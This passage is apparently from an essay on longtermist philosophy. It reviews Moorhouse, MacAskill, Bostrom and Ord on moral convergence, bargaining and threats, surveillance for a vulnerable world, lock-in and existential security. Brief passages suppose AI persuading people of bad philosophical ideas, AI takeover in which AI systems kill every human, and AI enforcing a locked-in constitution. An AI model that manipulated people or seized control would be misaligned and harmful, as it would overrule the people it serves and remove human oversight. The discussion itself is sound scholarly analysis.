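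A further problem is that much past progress came from oppressed people who protested and organised on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist because a society chose to stay small, or digital minds designed never to complain. Outsiders sometimes take up such causes, as Benjamin Lay did when he campaigned against slavery though he had never been enslaved himself. The growth of factory farming suggests that help from outsiders is much less reliable than protest by the victims.

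### More thought and better advice

Advanced AI could give everyone far more capacity to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulations of how their views would change over millions of years of thought. AI advisers could settle factual disputes, point out obvious errors in reasoning, and find arguments that no human would have thought of. If most moral disagreement comes from mistakes of fact or reasoning, people might come to hold similar moral views.

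People with time to think would still have to act on their conclusions. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them for help in carrying it out. People might likewise ask AI to reason only within a religion, or on the assumption that biological humans matter most. They might also reject a conclusion even if they knew that they would eventually reach it. For example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests special importance.

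Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find open-ended moral reflection senseless, expect it not to change their minds, or see their more reflective selves as alien. A patient adviser could try to persuade them, but that might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Moorhouse and MacAskill are giving only their impression of public opinion. That impression is weaker evidence about a society with thousands of safe years than about the next few decades, because such a society could teach people to value reflection.

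AI might also be worse at ethics than at other subjects. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* worried that AI might become better at persuading people of bad philosophical ideas than at finding good ones, because developers train AI on plentiful data or quick feedback, which philosophy lacks. Moorhouse agreed that the worry was not crazy, because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. Another participant expected AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophy requires only thought. A safe society could take its time with this problem, but it would still need a way to tell good moral reasoning from merely convincing reasoning.

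A commenter on *Against Maxipok* gave a more precise argument for convergence. People who want to do whatever is best will be unsure what that is, so they have reason to treat one another's opinions as evidence. Theorems about agreement imply that, under certain conditions, people who share their information in this way will end up with the same beliefs. They would then choose similar futures.

The best-known theorem of this kind, by the mathematician Robert Aumann, assumes that people start with the same prior probabilities. Moral disagreement may go deeper than differences in priors, because people differ over which intuitions count as evidence. The commenter also noted that the argument concerns only whether people would agree. Agreement would be good news for a safe civilisation only if the shared view were roughly right.

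### Whether very rich people would turn to moral aims

Another argument for optimism needs only a weak concern for morality. Suppose a person's preferences fit the formula

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. The function f levels off, because a second house adds less to a person's life than the first. The function g is roughly a straight line, because helping a second million people does about as much good as helping the first million. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

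For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be y/1,000,000, where x is the dollars a year a person spends on themselves and y is the dollars a year they spend on moral aims. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1/x, and an extra dollar on moral aims adds one millionth. The person therefore keeps the first million dollars and spends the rest on moral aims. With $100,000 a year they give nothing, with $2 million they give half, and with $1 billion they give 99.9%. If the moral preference were a thousand times weaker, they would keep the first billion, but with a trillion dollars a year they would still give away 99.9%.

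If people become millions of times richer, almost everyone with any moral concern might therefore devote nearly all their resources to moral ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept much of this argument. They think that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources would go towards preferences that level off slowly or never. But those preferences might be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as they can.

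A small difference in strength between two desires would then determine how a person spends their whole budget. If the person in the example also wants to own galaxies, and each dollar spent on galaxies adds 10% more utility than a dollar spent on moral aims, they will spend nothing on moral aims instead of nearly everything. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that some desires are limited in each person but unlimited in a group. A man who wants to be the richest person alive will stop once he succeeds, but if thousands of people share his ambition, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

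Even people who spend for truly moral reasons may have a mistaken aim. For example, a believer might fill many galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist. The quasilinear argument predicts how much people would spend on their moral views, but not whether those views are correct.

Evidence from today's rich is mixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. That low share seems to count against the argument, but billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate in a footnote that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend. Today's billionaires may also be far too poor, compared with a civilisation that owns galaxies, for their selfish wants to have levelled off.

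Saving could favour moral aims too. People who care about future generations have a reason to invest for longer, so their share of the world's wealth may grow even if they persuade no one. Moorhouse and MacAskill trace this idea partly to Paul Christiano's 2013 blog post *Why might the future be good?* If patient altruists start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%, they will own half of all wealth after about 470 years.

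Security makes this argument stronger, because a safe civilisation might well have 470 years. But patience also helps fanatics, and selfish people who expect to live for a million years. Altruists also gain little from saving if others divide up the galaxies before those savings have had time to grow.

### With moral facts and without them

In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is doubtful under both moral realism and antirealism, for different reasons. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and antirealists deny this.

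If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for people to converge on, and careful thinkers might all find them. But because these facts don't depend on human wishes, they could require something that people find strange or unpleasant. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill noted that what people want will conflict with what is best if the best future requires sacrifices from those alive or in power.

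Some philosophers think a sincere moral belief always motivates the person who holds it, at least to some degree. If so, people might avoid learning the moral truth, as they sometimes avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. Others think a person can hold a moral belief and be unmoved by it. If so, everyone might learn the moral truth but few might act on it.

If antirealism is true, and a good future is whatever a person would choose after ideal reflection, morality requires fewer things that people don't already want, but different people have less reason to end up wanting the same thing. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. If they had to settle ten such questions, with an independent 80% chance of compatible answers to each, they would have only an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.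 But their answers would be related and some disagreements would matter little, so the real chance of agreeing closely enough could be much higher.

Human nature might produce the missing agreement, since everyone is drawn towards pleasure and away from pain, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people also value hard exercise and sad films. Other commenters on their essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to a six-year-old who is sure of staying best friends with a classmate for ever, because both may change beyond recognition. This comparison is too dismissive, because a general wish for others to succeed doesn't require people to stay alike, and it could make compromise much easier.

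The realist half of the argument shows only that knowledge might fail to motivate people, not that it usually would. Even so, the two halves together make near-certainty about convergence hard to defend. Suppose someone gives antirealism a 10% probability, and convergence a 5% chance if antirealism is true. Even if convergence is certain under realism, its overall probability is only 90.5%.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the common middle position that humans would agree after reflection but aliens and AI systems would reach different conclusions. If the target is very narrow, shared human tastes may be too vague to lead everyone to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that either hardly any minds converge, or many different kinds do because something about the arguments or the experiences themselves leads them to the same view.

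### What could stop people who agreed

People who agreed about the good might still fail to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the obstacles "blockers". Extinction is the most obvious one, and existential security removes most of it. The others are harder to rule out:

- Competition and natural selection may shape the future without anyone choosing it, even if everyone would have chosen something better.
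- False ideas may spread more easily than true ones. Some may discourage doubt so effectively that people who adopt them never escape.
- Earlier generations may have made decisions that leave later ones unable to reach a mostly-great future.

Low existential risk gives little protection against a false idea that makes civilisation lose half its possible value, because a loss of that size probably wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe.

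### How trade could help a minority

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, if a good future is a narrow target, the most likely way to reach it is for some people to aim at it and bargain with everyone else. A collector who loves Roman coins can acquire most of the coins of one type while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people care about them less. Someone with unusual moral aims could likewise get much of what they want by trading with people who care less about it.

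Suppose environmentalists care mostly about the Milky Way, which they want to keep wild, and utilitarians want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the environmentalists value the Milky Way at 90 and all the distant galaxies at 10. The utilitarians value them at 1 and 99. If each group gets half of everything, each values its future at 50. If the environmentalists instead get the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the rest, they value their futures at 90 and 99, so each group gets a future it considers near-best.

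The result depends on what the other group wants and how much the minority can offer. The table shows the most the utilitarians could get without making the other group worse off than before the trade.

| Utilitarians' starting share of everything | Other group's value for the Milky Way and the distant galaxies | Utilitarians' result without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 and 10 | 50 | 99 |
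| 1% | 90 and 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 99.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 99 |
| 1% | 1 and 99 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, a tiny minority gets almost everything it wants because nobody else cares much about distant galaxies. In the last row, the majority wants the same galaxies for a different purpose, so the minority has nothing to offer that the majority would value more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the case in the last row will become typical. As people grow rich enough to satisfy their limited wants, they may begin to pursue goals that more galaxies would always help them achieve. Worshippers of two rival gods may then gain less from bargaining with each other than either would from bargaining with an environmentalist.

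Groups that want the same resources could still cooperate if one use served them both. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create a society that is both very blissful and very wise. If it achieved 90% of what each side wanted, both would do far better than if they split the resources evenly. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse thought there might also be room for compromise between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who hope for radically different successors.

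Advanced AI could make all these bargains easier by writing contracts that nobody can break and finding deals that humans would miss. But the timing of the bargains matters. While most people still have limited wants, they may give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they are extremely rich, they may want the galaxies for themselves. According to a footnote, people who don't yet know what they will want after reflection may also find it easier to agree on a fair procedure. A safe civilisation that waited until everyone had finished thinking could therefore find compromise harder than if it had agreed on some terms early.

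### Threats and unequal power

Bargaining also allows people to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he agrees, she may use the galaxies for something he considers worthless. If he refuses, and she has committed herself to carrying out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

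People who hold the best moral views may be especially vulnerable to threats, because they care about many potential victims and are less willing to make threats themselves. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats that people do carry out could be worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if carrying out the worst possible threats used 1% of all resources, and suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness, the future as a whole would be worse than extinction.

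A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that vast numbers of lives not worth living were unlikely as long as future beings could end their own lives, but made an exception for suffering that somebody creates to threaten altruists. Anyone making such a threat would have a reason to stop the victims from ending their lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts on trade therefore depend on both threats and the correct moral view.

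| If the correct view has | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit, good and bad counted jointly, bad not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| An upper limit, good and bad counted jointly, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| An upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless different groups' aims are compatible | Unlikely |
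| No upper limit, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they have not studied threats closely and that little public research exists, partly because discussing threats may encourage people to make them. A secure society would have time to outlaw threats. But the law would have to distinguish extortion from hard bargaining, and they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably told the two apart.

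Trade also fails if nobody with power aims at the good. Suppose one person in 1,000 would aim at it after reflection. A group of ten rulers chosen at random has only a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 is almost certain to include several. The chance may be lower for real rulers, because people who seize power may be less likely than average to care about what is best. In a democracy, a majority could ban the goods that a minority values most.

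Pessimism about convergence can tempt people to seek power, because if nobody else will ever share your values, the obvious way to get a future you would endorse is to control more of it. In Tremlett's symposium, the researcher Tyler John described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this strategy. They imagine someone who holds a billionth of the world's power, when the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have under that person's sole control. Increasing that person's power a hundredfold would raise that fraction only to a millionth. If many kinds of mind converge, the same person could probably achieve more by making survival or good decisions slightly more likely. In a reply to a reader in the discussion thread, Moorhouse also said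 that centralising power and hoping its holder chooses well could maximise the chance of a great future and still be a bad idea.

### Why divided resources lead to middling futures

If trade brings only small gains, each group will use its share of the universe in its own way. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that groups might divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. The value of the whole future would then be an average over the groups. Individuals could split their resources too, spending some on themselves, some on good causes and some on mistaken ones.

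Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of choosing the best use of its resources, and that other uses are worth nothing. If one group controls everything, the future has a 30% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. With ten equal groups, there is about a 15% chance that at least half the resources go to the best use, and a 3% chance that none do. With 1,000 groups, the future will almost certainly be worth between 26% and 34% of the best possible one. If the other uses were worth half as much as the best, the average value would rise to 65%, which counts as mostly great.

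Division therefore protects civilisation from the worst results of a single bad choice, but it can also make a mediocre result almost certain. The commenter who proposed the agreement argument concluded instead that if thousands of groups will average out to much the same total whatever anyone does, preventing extinction before the division may matter most. That could be good advice for people today, but such averaging would mean that a civilisation could survive, remain free and still very predictably fall short.

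The size of the shortfall depends on what share of resources altruists control. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants, who would compete for distant galaxies, as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then about one in 100 of those competitors would be. If the competitors have equal power and don't trade to mutual benefit, and if what the others do with their resources is nearly worthless, the future would achieve about 1% of its possible value. If value has an upper limit, a small share could be enough, provided other groups don't use theirs to produce suffering.

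These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of the share of possible value that humanity will achieve if it survives. In *What We Owe the Future* he had put it below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and compromise, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. A summary post, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), gives the same range and warns that it excludes the risk of astronomical suffering. The range is a personal judgement that the essay does not derive from a calculation. It covers all the ways humanity might survive, including rushed and unequal ones, so it may be too low for a civilisation that had time to think and had shared power widely.

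### Whether anyone has to aim at the good

Many good things happen without anyone intending them. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, but billions of people have had that effect by trying to enrich themselves and their families. Perhaps a safe and wealthy society would reach a mostly-great future in the same way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think people seeking the best life for themselves could bring about a good future if value consists in everyone's total wellbeing, and if anyone who has a truly good experience tends to recognise it as good. These people would then discover the same wonderful experiences. But the best experiences might require a mind so different from a human one that nobody could have them and remain the same person. Self-interest also gives people no reason to create happy beings who don't benefit them, and may lead them to create unhappy beings to serve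 them.

Defenders of markets make a stronger case. A commenter on MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) suggested that governments could prevent monopolies, tax harmful side effects, redistribute income, and otherwise let a good future emerge from free exchange. Another commenter replied that a perfectly working market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. That condition can hold even when the outcome is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. With the right redistribution beforehand, a market can in theory reach the best outcome, but people have to know what to redistribute and be willing to redistribute it.

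In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend democratic government together with markets as the best approach to the far future. They argue that writers who expect a narrow path underestimate the institutions that have repeatedly steered liberal societies past predicted crises. That record is a good reason to expect a liberal society to notice and repair failures that hurt its citizens, but a weaker reason to expect near-best results, because beings who can't vote or own property, and people who will never exist, have little influence on elections or prices.

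Some optimists think most of the work will be done once humanity can build AI that reliably does what people intend. A commenter on MacAskill's launch essay expected nearly optimal flourishing in that case, even if a few humans controlled the AI, because very few people would oppose flourishing given enough time to think. Another participant asked whose idea of flourishing the AI would follow. Even if few people would object to others doing well, a ruler with nothing against flourishing could still use most of the galaxies for something else.

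## Whether the means of reaching safety limit what can follow

The measures that make people safe might rule out the best future before they are ready to choose it, even if they would want it. Preventing a catastrophe may take constant surveillance, a world government or fixed rules for advanced AI, and any of these could outlast the danger and leave later generations with worse options.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

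Bostrom makes the best-known case for such measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that can't be un-invented and that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom thinks humanity was simply lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

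His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
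- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considered changing each of these features, as well as stopping technological development. He rejected a complete stop because it would mean permanent stagnation, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. He also expected little from changing people's motives. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take thousands of malicious users or only one, so he estimated that halving the number of malicious people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

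That left policing and global governance. Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Some states might refuse to watch their citizens this closely, or might have strong incentives to attack first, so the world would also need an institution able to compel them.

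Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views. He also acknowledged that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He did not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

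Even if the hypothesis is true, existential security may not require such extreme measures. By "devastation" Bostrom means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Civilisation could recover from a disaster of that size. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also stresses that Bostrom's claim about mass surveillance is narrow, since it concerns technologies such as a biological weapon that could kill billions of people if misused once.

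Other critics question the premises. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether we must assume that technology will keep developing. The first point is weak, because one person in a million is still about 8,000 people worldwide. The second is more relevant to a patient civilisation, which could avoid particular lines of research without giving up science. Bostrom himself recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

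### The question put to Ord

In a March 2020 Effective Altruism Forum thread collecting questions for Ord about *The Precipice*, one participant asked whether humanity might have to lock in important choices to become secure, before it had any chance to reflect. Policing and global governance on the scale Bostrom described might prevent the long reflection by creating a permanent totalitarian state, or by entrenching extreme caution and stifling free thought. Avoiding disastrous AI systems might also require choices that are hard to reverse, so people would need some idea beforehand of what to value.

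Ord addresses this tension in his book's notes, which MichaelA (2020) reproduces in a comment on *Quotes about the long reflection*. Ord wants to lock in as little as possible, but he accepts that protecting humanity's potential means locking in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe. He argues that a few constraints can reduce lock-in overall, because a catastrophe would close off far more options than they do.

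He also suggests making the commitment slightly soft. Instead of a strict limit on total risk for all future centuries, people could adopt something like a constitution, which later generations can change if they meet a very high bar. He would apply this even to deliberate extinction. A required delay or a large supermajority would prevent people from choosing it rashly, but still allow it in the unlikely event that they came to think it best.

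But a soft commitment is less secure than a strict one. If each century brings a 0.1% chance that people wrongly abandon their safeguards, the chance that they do so within 1,000 centuries is 63%. Ord's solution also works only if people can still use the procedure for changing the rules. Under constant surveillance, they might be too afraid to organise or argue for a change, even if the constitution allowed it.

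One way to avoid early lock-in with AI is to separate control of the systems from the choice of humanity's aims. In a 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill imagined obedient AI systems running the economy and thought it would be reckless to tell them to work out what was right and then do it. He wanted AI to supply arguments while humans made the judgements, perhaps handing over more decisions gradually. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues similarly that a small group that has to act alone to prevent a catastrophe should avoid locking in anyone's present moral opinions, including its own. But whoever controlled the AI in the meantime would have great power over how humanity chose its aims, so this approach reduces the danger of early lock-in without removing it.

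### When more safety makes the future worse

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, gives a formula for comparing the benefits of a safety measure with its costs. They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which people waste the time or money that the action would have used.
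- ΔEVₓ is the action's overall impact, meaning how much it raises the expected value of the future above the baseline.
- Pₓ and P_b are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline.
- Kₓ and K_b are the expected values of the future, with the action and with the baseline, if humanity avoids catastrophe.

The first part, (Pₓ − P_b)K_b, is the action's existential impact, the gain from a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second part, Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b), is its trajectory impact, the gain or loss from changing how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. The two parts add up to PₓKₓ − P_bK_b, which is the whole change in expected value if a catastrophic future is worth zero.

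MacAskill and Assadi apply this to an imaginary case called Strong World Government. Advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction from such an attack this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

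If a world government raises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 99% (P_b) to 100% (Pₓ) but lowers the value of a future without catastrophe from 100 (K_b) to 95 (Kₓ), its existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the world government is still the better choice.

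The answer depends on how long the danger would last. If the 1% risk returned every century, it would add up to 4.9% over five centuries and 5.9% over six. The world government would be justified if the danger would otherwise continue for at least six centuries and people had no better way to end it. A measure that looks too harmful when judged over one century can therefore be worthwhile for a civilisation that hopes to last for millions of years.

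### When nobody knows what safety requires

People deciding whether to accept such a measure may not know whether they need it. Suppose there is a probability p that the world is vulnerable, in which case the chance of an existential catastrophe without the measure is r. If the world isn't vulnerable, it is safe either way. The measure removes all the danger but permanently destroys a share c of the future's value. If a safe future without the measure is worth 1, then doing without the measure is worth 1 − pr on average, and adopting it is worth 1 − c. Adopting it is therefore better if

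pr > c, or equivalently p > c/r.

This table shows how likely the world must be to be vulnerable before the measure is worth its cost.

| Permanent loss of value | If catastrophe is certain in a vulnerable world | If its chance there is 50% | If its chance there is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | never worth it |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | never worth it |

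These thresholds fit Bostrom's remark that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as his hypothesis is likely. They also show that reasonable people may accept a large permanent loss to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened.

The thresholds are higher if the measure is itself dangerous. Suppose a world government has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, and otherwise reduces the value of the future by 5%. The expected value of the future is then 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, of its full value, so the measure is worthwhile only if pr is above 6.9%. Under maxipok, it would be justified whenever pr is above 2%.

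A measure that people can later reverse is much easier to justify. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, a vulnerable world is certain to suffer a catastrophe without the measure, and keeping the measure forever would reduce the future's value by 5%. Suppose also that people eventually find out whether they need it.

| Policy | Value if the measure is needed | Value if it isn't | Average |
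|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Permanent measure | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Measure with an 80% chance of ending if unneeded | 95 | 99 | 98.6 |
| Measure certain to end if unneeded | 95 | 100 | 99.5 |

If people have an 80% chance of ending a measure that proves unneeded, the measure also becomes worthwhile at a probability of vulnerability of about 1%, down from 5%. The table leaves out the value lost before people lift the measure, but even a thousand years worth nothing would be only a millionth of a billion-year future.

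People might never find out whether they needed the measure, though. If surveillance deters every attack, the world stays peaceful whether or not it was ever vulnerable, so people can't tell from the peace whether they can safely stop. Records of intercepted plots would help, but the officials who hold those records may not want to give up their powers.

The chance of reversal also depends on who is in charge, because good rulers would be more willing to give up emergency powers than rulers likely to abuse them. The philosopher Lukas Gloor makes a related point, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, about the argument that preventing extinction leaves later generations free to choose the future wisely. Gloor replies that this freedom helps mainly if thoughtful and compassionate people control the future, and in that case they would already have averted most bad outcomes.

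Bostrom considered building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. In the example above, suppose the system causes no permanent loss until people turn it on. It is then better than permanent surveillance only if they could turn it on in time in at least 53% of the cases where they needed it. Bostrom warns that people might have only hours or days after the danger became clear, while building a reliable system would take years.

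A standby system would also give anyone who seized it a ready-made tool of oppression, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve its use and giving officials only the information they need. Building such a system carefully in calm times might still be safer than building it in a panic.

A civilisation could therefore accept a permanent loss in the value of its future without making an unforced error, if the danger was real and it had no better option. People who had already reached existential security by gentler means would not face this choice, so the problem arises mainly on the way to safety.

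### Dichotomy made precise

The conflict between safety and quality would matter much less if likely futures were all either near-worthless or near-best. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this idea Dichotomy. It holds that the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has a probability distribution that is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Much of the probability is close to zero, much is around some high value, and little is in between.

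MacAskill and Assadi also give a precise version of Maxipok, which is that in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. They suggest that "near-best" could mean at least 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" at least 88%. Suppose that in one such decision, the best available action has an overall impact of 10, of which only 1 comes from reducing existential risk. If another available action has an existential impact of 4, this version of Maxipok is false, because the best action has only a quarter of the other action's existential impact.

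This version is stricter than Bostrom's original rule of thumb, and the world-government case doesn't show how often the original gives the wrong answer.

To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, one must also assume that people can change the total probability of the low cluster, and that any movement within a cluster is very small compared with the distance between the two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi call these assumptions fairly innocuous, but the second has to be very strict when existential risk is already low. If the remaining risk is 1%, eliminating it adds at most one percentage point to the future's expected value. Raising the high cluster from 97% to 99% of the best feasible future's value adds about two points. So Maxipok could give a secure society the wrong priorities even if every surviving civilisation were sure to reach a near-best future.

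Uncertainty makes Dichotomy harder to defend. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true and a 50% chance that the future's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The chance that it falls between 10 and 90 is then about 40%. With 90% confidence in Dichotomy, this chance drops to 8%, so a confident believer could still say that futures are mostly dichotomous. But the remaining 10% doubt can matter a great deal for what to do. If a reform would raise the value of a surviving future by 20 points if Dichotomy is false, and do nothing if it is true, the reform is worth about 2 points, while removing a 1% risk is worth at most 1 point.

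MacAskill and Assadi note an exception. If the best futures would be vastly better given Dichotomy than without it, the middling futures on other views would look close to worthless in comparison, and Dichotomy would survive the uncertainty. They consider the three main arguments for Dichotomy in turn:

- Decent societies might converge on the best future. Someone might think that objective moral facts, if they exist, would make this convergence happen, and that more is at stake if they exist. MacAskill and Assadi find the claim about stakes hard to assess, and reply that people could fail to converge even if such facts exist.
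- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving societies come close to. They compare this view with unlimited views by five methods, such as giving every view the same gap between the best and worst possible futures. None of the methods makes the best future better on the view with a limit.
- The best uses of resources might be far better than all others. Two of the five methods do make the best future better on this view, but they also give ever more weight to ever more extreme versions of it.

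The second reply is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on choosing the right method. The third doesn't rule out Dichotomy, since one of those two methods could be right.

### How a choice could last for ever

In the world-government case, the 5% loss is permanent. If the loss instead halved every million years, it would total only about 0.007% of the value of a billion-year future, and the government would have a net benefit of about 1 rather than a net loss of 4. The loss would have to last about 200 million years at full strength to outweigh the benefit.

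No human institution has lasted anywhere near a billion years. To have a 90% chance of surviving that long, an institution would need an annual risk of failure of about one in 10 billion. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore bases its case on two new ways to make arrangements last, rather than on the durability of existing governments.

Artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution written by humans or by the AI systems themselves. Human officials die, and their successors may want something different, but digital agents could make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places, and reload the original versions to check that their goals hadn't changed. A single world power with this technology might be able to preserve its system of government indefinitely.

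Copying an AI exactly would preserve its goals better than its policies. For example, an AI that enforced a right to life for every "person" would have to decide whether digital minds count as persons, and new evidence might change its answer. Copies would also share any flaw in the original. These are reasons to doubt that AI could stop a whole society from changing, though it might still keep the same group in power or prevent anyone from amending the constitution.

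The other mechanism is the division of space, which could be permanent if star systems are easier to defend than to attack. Attackers would have to travel or strike across light years, while defenders could create protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. MacAskill and Assadi think the first owners' values and governments would become permanent too. But defences against outsiders don't stop a society from changing internally, so the owners' values would be locked in only if something else, such as AI enforcement, prevented that.

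Earlier events could have lasting effects by shaping how people develop advanced AI or begin to divide up space. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who takes power for ten years and uses that time to find a way to rule for another 20. If advanced AI arrives during those 20 years, the dictator can use it to stay in power indefinitely. An emergency safety measure could last in the same way if it was still in force when either event happened.

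MacAskill and Assadi call the opposing view persistence scepticism. It holds that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships, world wars and great changes in values. They point out that this view doesn't support Maxipok, because many existential catastrophes don't involve extinction. It supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that civilisation originating from humans survives. Someone following that rule wouldn't work to prevent an AI takeover, because a civilisation of AI systems would survive even if they killed every human.

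Persistence scepticism makes harsh safety measures seem less harmful in the long run, because their effects would fade. But it also casts doubt on existential security, because the institutions and habits that Ord relies on to keep existential risk low would fade too. Someone who expects safeguards to last for millions of years can't easily assume that the harm they do will disappear. The most plausible way to hold both beliefs is to argue that people would keep repairing safeguards they wanted and would gradually remove harmful rules. That may be true in a free society, but not in one where the safeguards themselves prevent reform.

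MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They give no calculation for this estimate, which depends heavily on how soon AI and space settlement develop. They suggest delaying lock-in or improving what people lock in. For example, governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or write treaties on digital rights that expire unless renewed. They could also prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. More generally, MacAskill and Assadi want people to attend to "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

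### Viatopia as a wider target

Two societies can have the same low existential risk but very different prospects if one depends on permanent surveillance and an unchangeable constitution, while the other depends on trust, good defences and institutions that people can reform. MacAskill's concept of viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, distinguishes between them. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents it as an intermediate stage. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia could be.

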